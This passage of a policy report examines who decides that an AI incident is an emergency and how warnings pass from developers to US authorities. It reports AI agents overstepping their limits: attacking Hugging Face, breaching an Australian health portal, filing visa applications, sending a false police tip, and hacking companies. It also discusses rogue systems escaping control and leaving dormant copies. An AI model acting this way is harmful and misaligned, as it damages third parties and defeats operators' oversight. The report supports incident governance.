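# Who decides that an AI incident is an emergency: decision rights from technical bodies to political leaders

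## What has to be decided, and by whom, when an AI incident grows

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its operator authorised. Many incidents stay within the company that runs the system, where engineers find the fault, fix it and write it up. Others affect hospitals, banks or strangers' computer networks, and people in government then have to decide whether the incident is an emergency and, if so, what they are allowed to do about it. A *decision right* is the recognised authority of a named office to make a particular decision of this kind.

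Most governments settled these rights long ago for floods and epidemics, but the argument over AI continues. After the "rogue" agent incidents of summer 2026, US lawmakers proposed several bills for a "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI system down fast. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would decide to use the switch, what it would shut off and when anyone would be justified in using it.

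### The six acts inside "escalation"

Writers on AI emergencies use the word "escalation" to mean different things. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US federal government, uses it to mean that officials recognise a warning as serious and pass it up to senior officials. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), an incident "escalates" when it needs international coordination. Neither meaning includes declaring an emergency. It is safer to break escalation into six acts: notify, assess, recommend, declare, order measures and stand down.

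To notify is to tell a government body that an incident has happened or may have happened. The developer's staff are usually in the best position to do this, and they don't need to have decided whether the incident is an emergency. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes keeping notification separate from that decision. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and the agency would then coordinate any containment.

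Assessing an incident means establishing what the system did, whether it is still doing it and how far the damage could spread. This is technical work, and the people doing it may well have to say that they can't tell yet.

A recommendation is a technical body's formal advice for or against declaring an emergency. It requires a different kind of judgement from the assessment, because it weighs the harm of acting against the harm of waiting. An engineer who can say exactly what a model did has no special authority to judge how many hospitals it is acceptable to disrupt as a precaution.

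An emergency is declared when an office with the authority to do so formally states that one exists. Ordering measures means issuing binding instructions, such as to suspend a model. The drastic version of such an order is an emergency shutdown, which *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes as a way for an organisation to quickly halt the processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event.

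An official may have the right to give an order that nobody is able to carry out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. It also cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The paper criticises current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting implementation, so anyone assigning decision rights should also consider how the decisions would be carried out.

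The decision to stand down gets the least attention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containing a runaway system from neutralising it, and warns that officials who relax containment before removing the threat end up back where they started. A hostile system might have left dormant copies of itself on other devices. Officials can also err the other way and keep exceptional powers after the danger has passed.

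The six acts require different strengths, so different offices can perform them. The person who notifies must be close to the system, and the assessor must understand it. Whoever declares the emergency will have to defend that decision to people who lost money or liberty because of it. Whoever stands the emergency down should ideally not have grown comfortable with the extra powers.

### Declaration, activation and the ordinary order

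Newspapers tend to report three quite different things as "the government's emergency response".

Declaring an emergency often gives officials legal powers they lack in normal times. These powers can be very broad, because legislators wrote many of the statutes with other disasters in mind. According to the Cato Institute essay *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, many US state governors can suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property once they declare an emergency. Such powers suit a flood, but it is unclear whether they are relevant to a misbehaving AI agent.

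Activation means starting a crisis committee or a coordination procedure, and it need not give officials any new legal powers. Australia's coordination body, for example, can quickly convene the operators of critical infrastructure, but the country risks meeting an AI incident with "no clear authority to respond", according to an article in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute.

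Regulators can issue ordinary orders without an emergency, using powers they always hold, and the effects can still be enormous. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order, a tool of trade regulation, requiring Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order became in practice a global shutdown.

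A government can therefore issue orders without declaring an emergency. It can also activate a committee without ordering anything, reject a recommendation, or declare an emergency and use none of the new powers. A state that "has emergency arrangements for AI" may have procedures for only some of these steps, so it helps to ask which ones.

### The offices that could hold the rights

Seven kinds of office are often candidates to make these decisions, and the table gives the usual pattern for each. It is a rough guide, since a country's law can change any entry. The last column assumes a country with competitive elections.

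| Office | Knowledge | Speed | Legal power | Accountability to voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows first and most about the model; sees little of the harm outside its own systems | Fastest: can switch off what it hosts | Over its own systems only | None |
| Testing institute | Strong on models it has examined; depends on access | Fast if it already knows the model | Usually none | Indirect, through a minister |
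| AI regulator | Good on companies' duties and filings; thinner on live events | Slow, built for due process | Over developers, within its statute | Indirect |
| Sector regulator (banking, energy, health) | Strong on the service that is failing; weak on the model | Often fast, with practised routines | Over firms in its sector, rarely over the developer | Indirect |
| Crisis committee | Pools what its members know | Fast once someone convenes it | Usually none beyond what members bring | Through the ministers who sit on it |
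| Minister | Depends on briefing | Fast if reachable and persuaded | Often wide | Strong |
| Head of government | Depends on briefing, with the least time to absorb it | Fast if reachable, but everything competes for attention | Usually widest | Strongest |

No row is strong in all four columns, which is the basic difficulty in assigning decision rights and the reason designers split them up. Every split creates a *handoff*, a point where responsibility for a decision passes from one body to another and things can go wrong.

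The developer's row is the most disputed. Some US politicians want developers to keep the shutdown decision. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Senator John Kennedy said that the companies that own the models should control the switch, and that no government should. The first two columns support his position, but a developer deciding whether its own product is an emergency has a lot of money at stake. Wasil and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a hypothetical but plausible scenario in which a company's evaluations show dangerous capabilities and its managers deploy the system anyway, because they fear that a less cautious rival will overtake them.

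The developer's knowledge is also incomplete. Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which a company can see that its model gave someone help with a weapon, or that a thief has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but cannot see what happened next. The police or a hospital may see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. Because no single actor can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself for these risks, someone other than the developer has to combine the information.

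Testing institutes may understand a model well but have no formal position when it matters. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends that governments establish them in advance as public authorities with formal crisis-response roles. The best evidence that a technical body can lead comes from WannaCry, a ransomware attack that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre was still new, and Chatham House credits its technical credibility with enabling it to coordinate the response. However, WannaCry was a favourable test because the fix was simple and hardly anyone disputed the experts. During COVID-19, politicians and the public fought over expertise itself, and technical standing gave experts far less influence.

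### Four ways an allocation fails

*The body with the information lacks the power to act.* The World Health Organization declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, but it could not enforce a common response. Sweden relied largely on voluntary measures, while China imposed mandatory quarantines. An AI testing institute with no route to a decision-maker would be weaker still, because it could not even declare an emergency.

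*The empowered body is uninformed.* Wasil and colleagues imagine a government staffer who tells a senior official that a new AI system has become very good at AI research. The official lacks the background to see why this matters for national security and dismisses it. The example is a good one because this danger, unlike a bomb, isn't obvious to someone without that background.

*The decider is absent.* An office has the power to decide, but nobody there acts in time. During the WannaCry attack, central advice did not reach some of the trusts that run hospitals for England's National Health Service early enough, so local managers shut down their own systems as a precaution, based on whatever they knew. That evening an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain name. Chatham House puts the cost to the health service at £92 million.

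*Nobody has to decide.* In an *ownership gap*, several bodies could make the decision but none has a duty to. This is the hardest of the four to spot in advance, because an organisation chart will show plenty of authority. The gap is worse when there is no threshold for declaring an emergency, because each office can then justify continuing to monitor. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The gap is also wider when an incident crosses borders. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a writer with five years in emergency humanitarian response, asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

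Nikita Saran, a crisis manager at Microsoft, writes in DRJ's *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis* that ambiguity over authority is the most common source of delay in companies. This is a practitioner's judgement, and she gives no count to support it, but it fits the government cases above.

### Declaring too late and declaring wrongly

Whoever has the right to declare an emergency can make two mistakes. They can declare a real emergency too late or not at all, or they can declare one that doesn't exist or is too small to justify what follows.

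A late decision does the most damage when the harm can't be reversed. Once a developer has released a model's weights to the public, they can't be recalled, and the only option left is to manage the consequences. Decisions can also come late when no single harm looks urgent. Gomez and colleagues cite an episode in which the AI system Grok produced around 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. An office that judged each image separately would have found a moderate harm every time and never reached the threshold.

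The same paper applies its own escalation framework to ten incidents. Five are classed as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard", and the discarded incidents include an alleged ricin plot that the paper considers a near miss. This shows that a carefully built filter can drop incidents a minister would want to hear about, though ten hand-picked cases cannot show how often governments would miss an emergency.

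A wrong declaration or order can harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* points out that the June order against Anthropic cut off users in the UK without warning. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a shutdown triggered too aggressively, or without clear standards, could itself cause economic harm. The most severe measures in Gruetzemacher's scheme include shutting down power and industrial production, and he notes that losing power infrastructure could directly affect life-support equipment. Officials who have declared one false emergency will also find it harder to convince people that the next one is real.

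Saran thinks that escalating too little is consistently worse than escalating too much. That may be right for a company whose worst false alarm leads to an embarrassing press release and a weekend of wasted work, but it is much less obvious for a state that could black out a region in response to a false alarm.

The threshold for each of the six acts should depend on how easily the act can be reversed. A mistaken notification wastes a few hours of an official's time, so the bar for notifying should be very low. A mistaken activation takes up an evening for some senior people. Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction among containment measures. He thinks that governments and firms can prepare "circuit-breakers", automatic interventions that reset quickly, like a trading halt on a stock exchange, with fairly little political difficulty, whereas heavier measures against a hostile system need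 authorisation at national-security level. A single threshold for all six acts would be too high for notification or too low for drastic measures such as a blackout.

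## Passing the warning and the decision from developer to government

The bar for notifying a government should be low, but someone still has to decide to notify it. In the incidents of 2026, that person usually worked for the company whose model had caused the problem. Developers hold this decision right because they run the systems. Governments begin to share it only after a developer or a victim contacts them.

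### Why the developer starts with every right

An AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions through software tools, leaves most of the evidence of its actions on its developer's machines. In October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), National Security Agency (NSA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised developers on what to keep after an incident. According to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by lawyers in National Law Review, the list includes the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), network logs, the agent's reasoning traces and the tool calls that the system rejected. An official who wants to know what the agent did has to ask the developer for nearly all of this evidence.

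The developer can also stop the model without asking anyone, by ending the run, pausing similar agents and revoking their credentials. A ministry that wants the same result has to find a legal power, draft an order and rely on the developer to carry it out. On the first day, then, the developer holds every decision right except the right to formally declare an emergency, which the government can't use until it learns of the incident.

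But the developer's logs cover only its own systems, so only the victim can see what the agent's commands did on the victim's systems. The co-founder of the security company Mitiga points this out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* His company has an interest in victims buying more security, but he is right about the logs. The victim may also notice the attack before the developer does, as happened in July.

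### What the handoff has to settle

A developer's warning needs someone in government to receive it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides of a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated government body. A developer could regularly share safety lessons at conferences without telling the government that one of its agents is inside a hospital's network.

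The handoff also has to settle what the developer may still decide alone. The developer should be able to stop its own model without an official's approval, because waiting would prolong the harm. The October advice also leaves restarting to the developer's leadership, who should resume only when they are satisfied with the risk, as National Law Review explains, but this gives the decision to people who lose money every day the model is idle.

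In November a panel of experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain its system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The developer would act first and the state would step in only if it refused, which is sensible because the developer can act fastest. But this works only if officials know that a system needs to be contained. If the company doesn't tell them, its staff may be the only people who can. The panel also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

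The agencies also want the developer to warn the victims, including third parties whose systems the agent used to reach its final target. The warning needs to be quick because organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to the Mitiga co-founder, and a victim who hears later than that may have nothing left to investigate.

### Hugging Face, July

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI told the public the next day.

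The White House knew by then or soon after. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident* cites an official who said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed on the disclosure. That account doesn't establish who briefed him or whether he heard before everyone else did. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, spoke to OpenAI employees after the announcement. Two members of the House proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.

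OpenAI disclosed its finding a day after making it. That was quick, although Hugging Face had already made the attack public and people were bound to ask who was behind it.

No American rule seems to have required OpenAI to tell anyone in government about the incident. California has a reporting law for frontier developers, but its officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from GovAI, an AI governance think tank. OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union. Fischer and Presta report in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the EU's AI Office judged the notice insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether the EU's reporting duty covered the attack.

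### The Medicare portal, June to September

On 18 June an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI did this by emailing a general public inbox.

OpenAI chose when to report the breakout and whom to tell. No US federal law clearly requires a company to report a breakout of this kind. Some state laws set reporting deadlines, but Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout has clearly met the definition those laws use.

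OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. Checking the facts before telling anyone is usually sensible, but here it gave the Australians about a month less to search their own records. With a 90-day retention period, the logs from the day of the breach would have been six days from deletion.

The other seven or eight weeks passed before OpenAI knew anything. A deadline that runs from discovery would have avoided the month's delay but not those weeks.

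Sending the email to the agency's general inbox also did harm. Whoever reads that inbox is unlikely to have a procedure for handling an AI company's report of a break-in, or the authority to wake a minister. The email barely counts as notifying the government, because nobody responsible for assessing AI incidents had to read it.

### The visa applications, May to October

One of Anthropic's test models submitted an incomplete visa application through the US State Department's live website in May and 19 more in August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

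Again the developer decided whether to report the incident, and no federal rule clearly required it to. This was the mildest of the three incidents by any ordinary measure of harm, but it produced the strongest official reaction, perhaps because the website belonged to the government and certainly because a new White House body was looking for its first task. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the visa case prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force Trump had set up on 4 October.

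Anthropic disclosed another episode, with a different kind of delay. On 18 July one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it 72 days later, in late September, and the department learned of it in early October. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip. A strict notification deadline would have shortened the delay by a few days at most, while better monitoring of the agents could have shortened it by two months.

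### What Washington asked for in October

By 9 October the Super Intelligence Force had told AI developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy the harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying Axios. The same account mentions no way to check compliance and no sanction, though Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

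The demand does not seem to have been legally binding. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that on 17 October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, called an incident-reporting process a central priority. He cited the visa case as a reason to consider making reporting mandatory, which suggests that it wasn't already. Clayton also said that he had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems, but he cited no power to give that instruction.

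According to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting two days before Clayton's interview and assigned Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Defense Department, to design the process by which developers would report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. His fellow vice chair Scott Kupor wanted a check on what companies report. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes his suggestion that independent auditors could report to company boards, while officials keep the ability to verify compliance. An auditor who found an unreported incident would then tell the board first, and the board would have to decide whether to tell anyone else, as OpenAI had to in August.

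NIST issued its advice to developers on 16 October, jointly with the NSA and CISA, under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. The ten practices are voluntary. They apply to what the agencies call a *control incident*, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies define a *near-miss* as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

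Under the reporting practices, developers should first tell the affected parties and meet their existing legal duties, including reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should then voluntarily share the AI-specific details with CAISSI, the model-testing body within NIST, and with the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Sending the voluntary report to two recipients creates a small risk that neither takes responsibility for it, since each may assume the other is reading it.

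The word "uninstructed" in the definition excludes anything an outside attacker made the agent do, for example through a prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks the agent's instructions). A developer often can't rule out an attacker without investigating. If it waits until it knows whether the event qualifies, it repeats the Medicare mistake. It would do better to send a first notice that leaves the cause open.

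The Mitiga co-founder objects that the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, while none of the victims he lists was doing either when an agent reached it. Some of this may change. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and examine what reporting AI incidents require. Participants in the workshop behind that plan warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, so a process that starts with someone writing an email could be too slow.

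### What starts the clock

The rules and proposals differ in their deadlines and, more importantly, in what triggers them. Fischer and Presta describe the laws in the table, and CalMatters describes the Californian proposal.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | "Critical safety incident", narrowly defined | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
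| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours |
| California expert panel | Proposal, November 2026 | Critical safety incident, with wider reporting in general | 48 hours |
| EU AI Act | In force | "Serious incident" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| Super Intelligence Force | Public demand, no sanction specified | Incidents involving the developer's models | Immediately |
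| Ortega's incident regime | Proposal, 2025 | Any event that weakens a claim in the developer's safety case | Immediately, and within 24 hours of discovery |

Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours has no effect on incidents outside the legal definition, and the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's definition. GovAI's brief bases its criticism on this case, arguing that current regimes do not reliably ensure that anyone reports an incident, investigates it independently or learns from it. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and the developers' own announcements. The brief also faults the EU regime for not requiring independent external investigations or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

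GovAI would extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It would require independent investigation of serious cases, specify which data developers must preserve, and require developers to plan repairs and have someone check that they are made. It also asks for more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions to its developer, because a company can't report an incident if it doesn't know its agents were involved. Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

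Including near-misses could give officials more reports than they can handle. The Mitiga co-founder counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions disclosed by four developers between July and October, and he thinks the true number is above 80. A small office could read 80 reports in that period, since that is less than one a day. But near-misses would add an unknown number, and the agencies still list severity scores as future work, so the office would have no agreed way to decide which reports to read first.

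Under Ortega's proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, the developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system to the public. This document sets out claims about why the system is safe enough, and the proposal defines an incident as any event that weakens one of those claims. An incident starts the 24-hour clock. Once the agency has coordinated any containment, it has the authority to obtain information about the cause.

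The advantage of this design is that the developer doesn't have to judge how bad the event was. If OpenAI had claimed that its agents stay within the targets it gives them, the discovery in August would have contradicted that claim. Neither the Australian portal's lack of importance nor the unfinished investigation would have been a reason to wait. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* presents the definition as a compromise between missing threats and raising unnecessary alarms. A narrow definition misses attacks, a wide one wastes the responders' time, and a complicated one delays everybody while they work out whether the event counts.

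The proposal asks for the case before public deployment, which leaves a gap during testing. In the 2026 incidents, the agents that attacked Hugging Face and the model that filed the visa applications were both being tested. An unreleased system may have no written claims for an event to weaken. GovAI's recommendation to cover training, evaluation and internal use would close most of this gap if the developer had to write a shorter case before testing began. The word "coordinates" also leaves unclear whether an agency coordinating a containment could overrule a developer that considers the matter closed.

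### Penalties or protection

The argument for penalties starts from how companies behaved without them. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and some only after independent researchers had found them. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so because *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Without a penalty for staying silent, a company has good reason to fix the problem quietly and avoid bad publicity.

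Officials also made threats. Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Kupor promised to coordinate with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Michael vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against developers that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The June order against Anthropic had already shown how much such controls can hurt. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks.

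Existing law may not support all this. The main US anti-hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when the agent acted by itself. Legal experts have similar doubts about product liability. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Uncertain liability does little to deter carelessness, and it encourages companies to keep as few written records as possible.

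The case for protecting candid reports begins with the risk that they will be used against the developer. Hoefer points out that such a report sets out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. National Law Review expects the voluntary October practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. It already advises companies to run investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, so that they can keep the findings confidential in court. An investigation run this way seems unlikely to lead to a candid report to the government.

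On 12 November the task force backed liability relief, but accounts differ on which companies it meant to protect. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, officials advised agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) likewise describes relief for AI companies whose models carry out attacks. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes relief for companies that suffer such attacks because AI overwhelmed their defences.

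Geller's reading seems more likely. The passage he quotes is about organisations that until recently had reasonable protections in place, which describes victims, and the administration's spokesperson spoke of encouraging critical infrastructure operators to come forward without fear of legal consequences. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed official. If Geller is right, the advice gives a bank a reason to report that an agent broke in, but it gives the agent's developer no new reason to report anything. On either reading, the advice is for federal agencies, so Bonta can continue his lawsuit.

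A government can combine penalties with protection by fining companies that notify it late and promising not to use an early notice against the company that sent it. GovAI recommends trying out safe-harbour arrangements to encourage candid, early reporting. It is hard to decide how much the promise should cover. If it covers the whole incident, a reckless developer can gain immunity just by sending an email. If it covers only the contents of the notice, regulators can still build a case from other evidence. That will still worry the developer's lawyers, but the government will learn of the incident while it can still act.

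Michael's reporting process appears to have been unfinished at the start of December. He described progress on national standards at the November meeting, but Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that companies decide how, when and what to report. In *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, an op-ed that Yang reposted on 3 December, Wasinger and Yang (2026) also treat the task force's recommendations on incident reporting as still to come. The task force's 120 days end in February 2027.

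## Finding who can declare an emergency in the United States

No federal statute names the official who must decide whether an AI incident is an emergency. A president could try to apply several existing emergency laws to such an incident, and in June the Commerce Department stopped two models without declaring an emergency. Finding out who holds the power requires separately identifying the people who may advise, the person who may declare an emergency and the officials who may give a developer an order.

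### Who may recommend

The Super Intelligence Force has the best access to the President. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the force answers to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump didn't say in his announcement what authority it would have. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Defense Department. Neither the Commerce Secretary nor the Homeland Security Secretary is among them, although the Commerce Department issued the June order and houses the model-testing body CAISSI, and the Department of Homeland Security runs the cybersecurity agency CISA.

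The group adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that the group also gave Michael the reporting process and set up a committee on critical infrastructure under Kupor and one on law enforcement and responsibility under Ferguson. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to the White House's account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

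The task force can therefore advise the President that an AI incident is an emergency, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it can declare one or bind a developer. It is also temporary, so an agency that includes it in its emergency plans may soon have to revise them. Its 120 days end on 12 February 2027 if counted from the October meeting, as Stan does, or on 1 February if counted from Trump's announcement on 4 October.

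Kupor has promised contingency plans, which could answer some of these questions. Michael said on 4 November that the group would set out all the laws that apply to AI labs "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. Neither document seems to have appeared by early December. The task force did issue its November advice on reporting and liability, but the advice doesn't settle who declares an emergency.

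An older, informal route to the President also runs through Wiles. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes her as a central figure in the response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. She joined the White House meetings with the company and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Since the task force reports to both her and Trump, a recommendation to declare an emergency would probably still pass through her office.

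The technical part of that recommendation ought to come from CAISSI, but the centre is in poor shape. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lost the job within days of taking it in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute, NIST, is now also its acting director. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of particular models had stopped. It has still published some guidance, co-authoring the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA.

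On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, and it doesn't name the office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy. Others think that working closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

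The second view is somewhat persuasive for emergencies. A tester who finds something alarming would normally have to get the warning through NIST and then the Commerce Department before anyone near the President heard it, and a direct line would skip both. But because the line is informal, nobody who receives the warning has a clear duty to reply. And while CAISI isn't publishing its evaluations, outsiders can't check whether its advice changed on the way to the President. The direct line would be much less worrying if CAISI resumed publication.

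CAISSI may also lack the methods to answer the question a president would ask. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world. Older tests check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and can miss a serious mistake made along the way.

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues proposed a dedicated AI emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. They also proposed hotlines staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Nobody appears to have asked CAISI to act as that unit or to staff the hotlines.

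### Who may declare

Only the President can declare a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 doesn't define "national emergency", so he could declare one over an AI incident by signing a declaration. But the Act gives him no powers to respond, so he has to name the other statutes whose powers he intends to use. He also has to publish the declaration and send it to Congress. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which he can veto.

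The president would most likely invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis of most American sanctions. It lets the president block property and prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The threat must come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. A foreign group running a stolen copy of an American model would easily meet that test. An American company's AI agent running out of control on American servers would meet it only if government lawyers could argue convincingly that its foreign users, or copies running abroad, made a substantial part of the threat foreign.

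IEEPA also exempts the exchange of "informational materials", such as films and publications. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers, or even a model's weights, are informational materials too.

The Stafford Act of 1988 is the main law for disaster relief. A governor normally asks for help first, but the President can declare an emergency without a request when the federal government has primary responsibility, as Bill Clinton did after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. The Act defines an emergency as any occasion when states need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe, which is broad enough to include an AI agent disabling a region's hospitals. The government could then send staff, equipment and money, but it could not use the Act to make a developer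 shut down an AI system.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies directly to companies, and its main power does not require a declared emergency. The President can make a firm accept government contracts and fulfil them before other customers' orders when national defence requires it. Congress defined national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Officials could therefore require a cloud company to give federal investigators computing capacity first, or a security firm to help an affected hospital before its other clients.

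It is less clear that the President could use the Act to stop a model. The Act lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and a lawyer might argue that this includes taking computing capacity away from a dangerous system. That would be a stretch, because Congress wrote the law to get things produced, and it limits when the President can use these powers to control civilian markets. The Act also lets the President gather information, and President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, so a planner should check that they are in force.

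Presidential Policy Directive 41 (2016) divides the response to cyberattacks among three agencies. The Justice Department investigates the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence.

### How section 215A separates declaring from ordering

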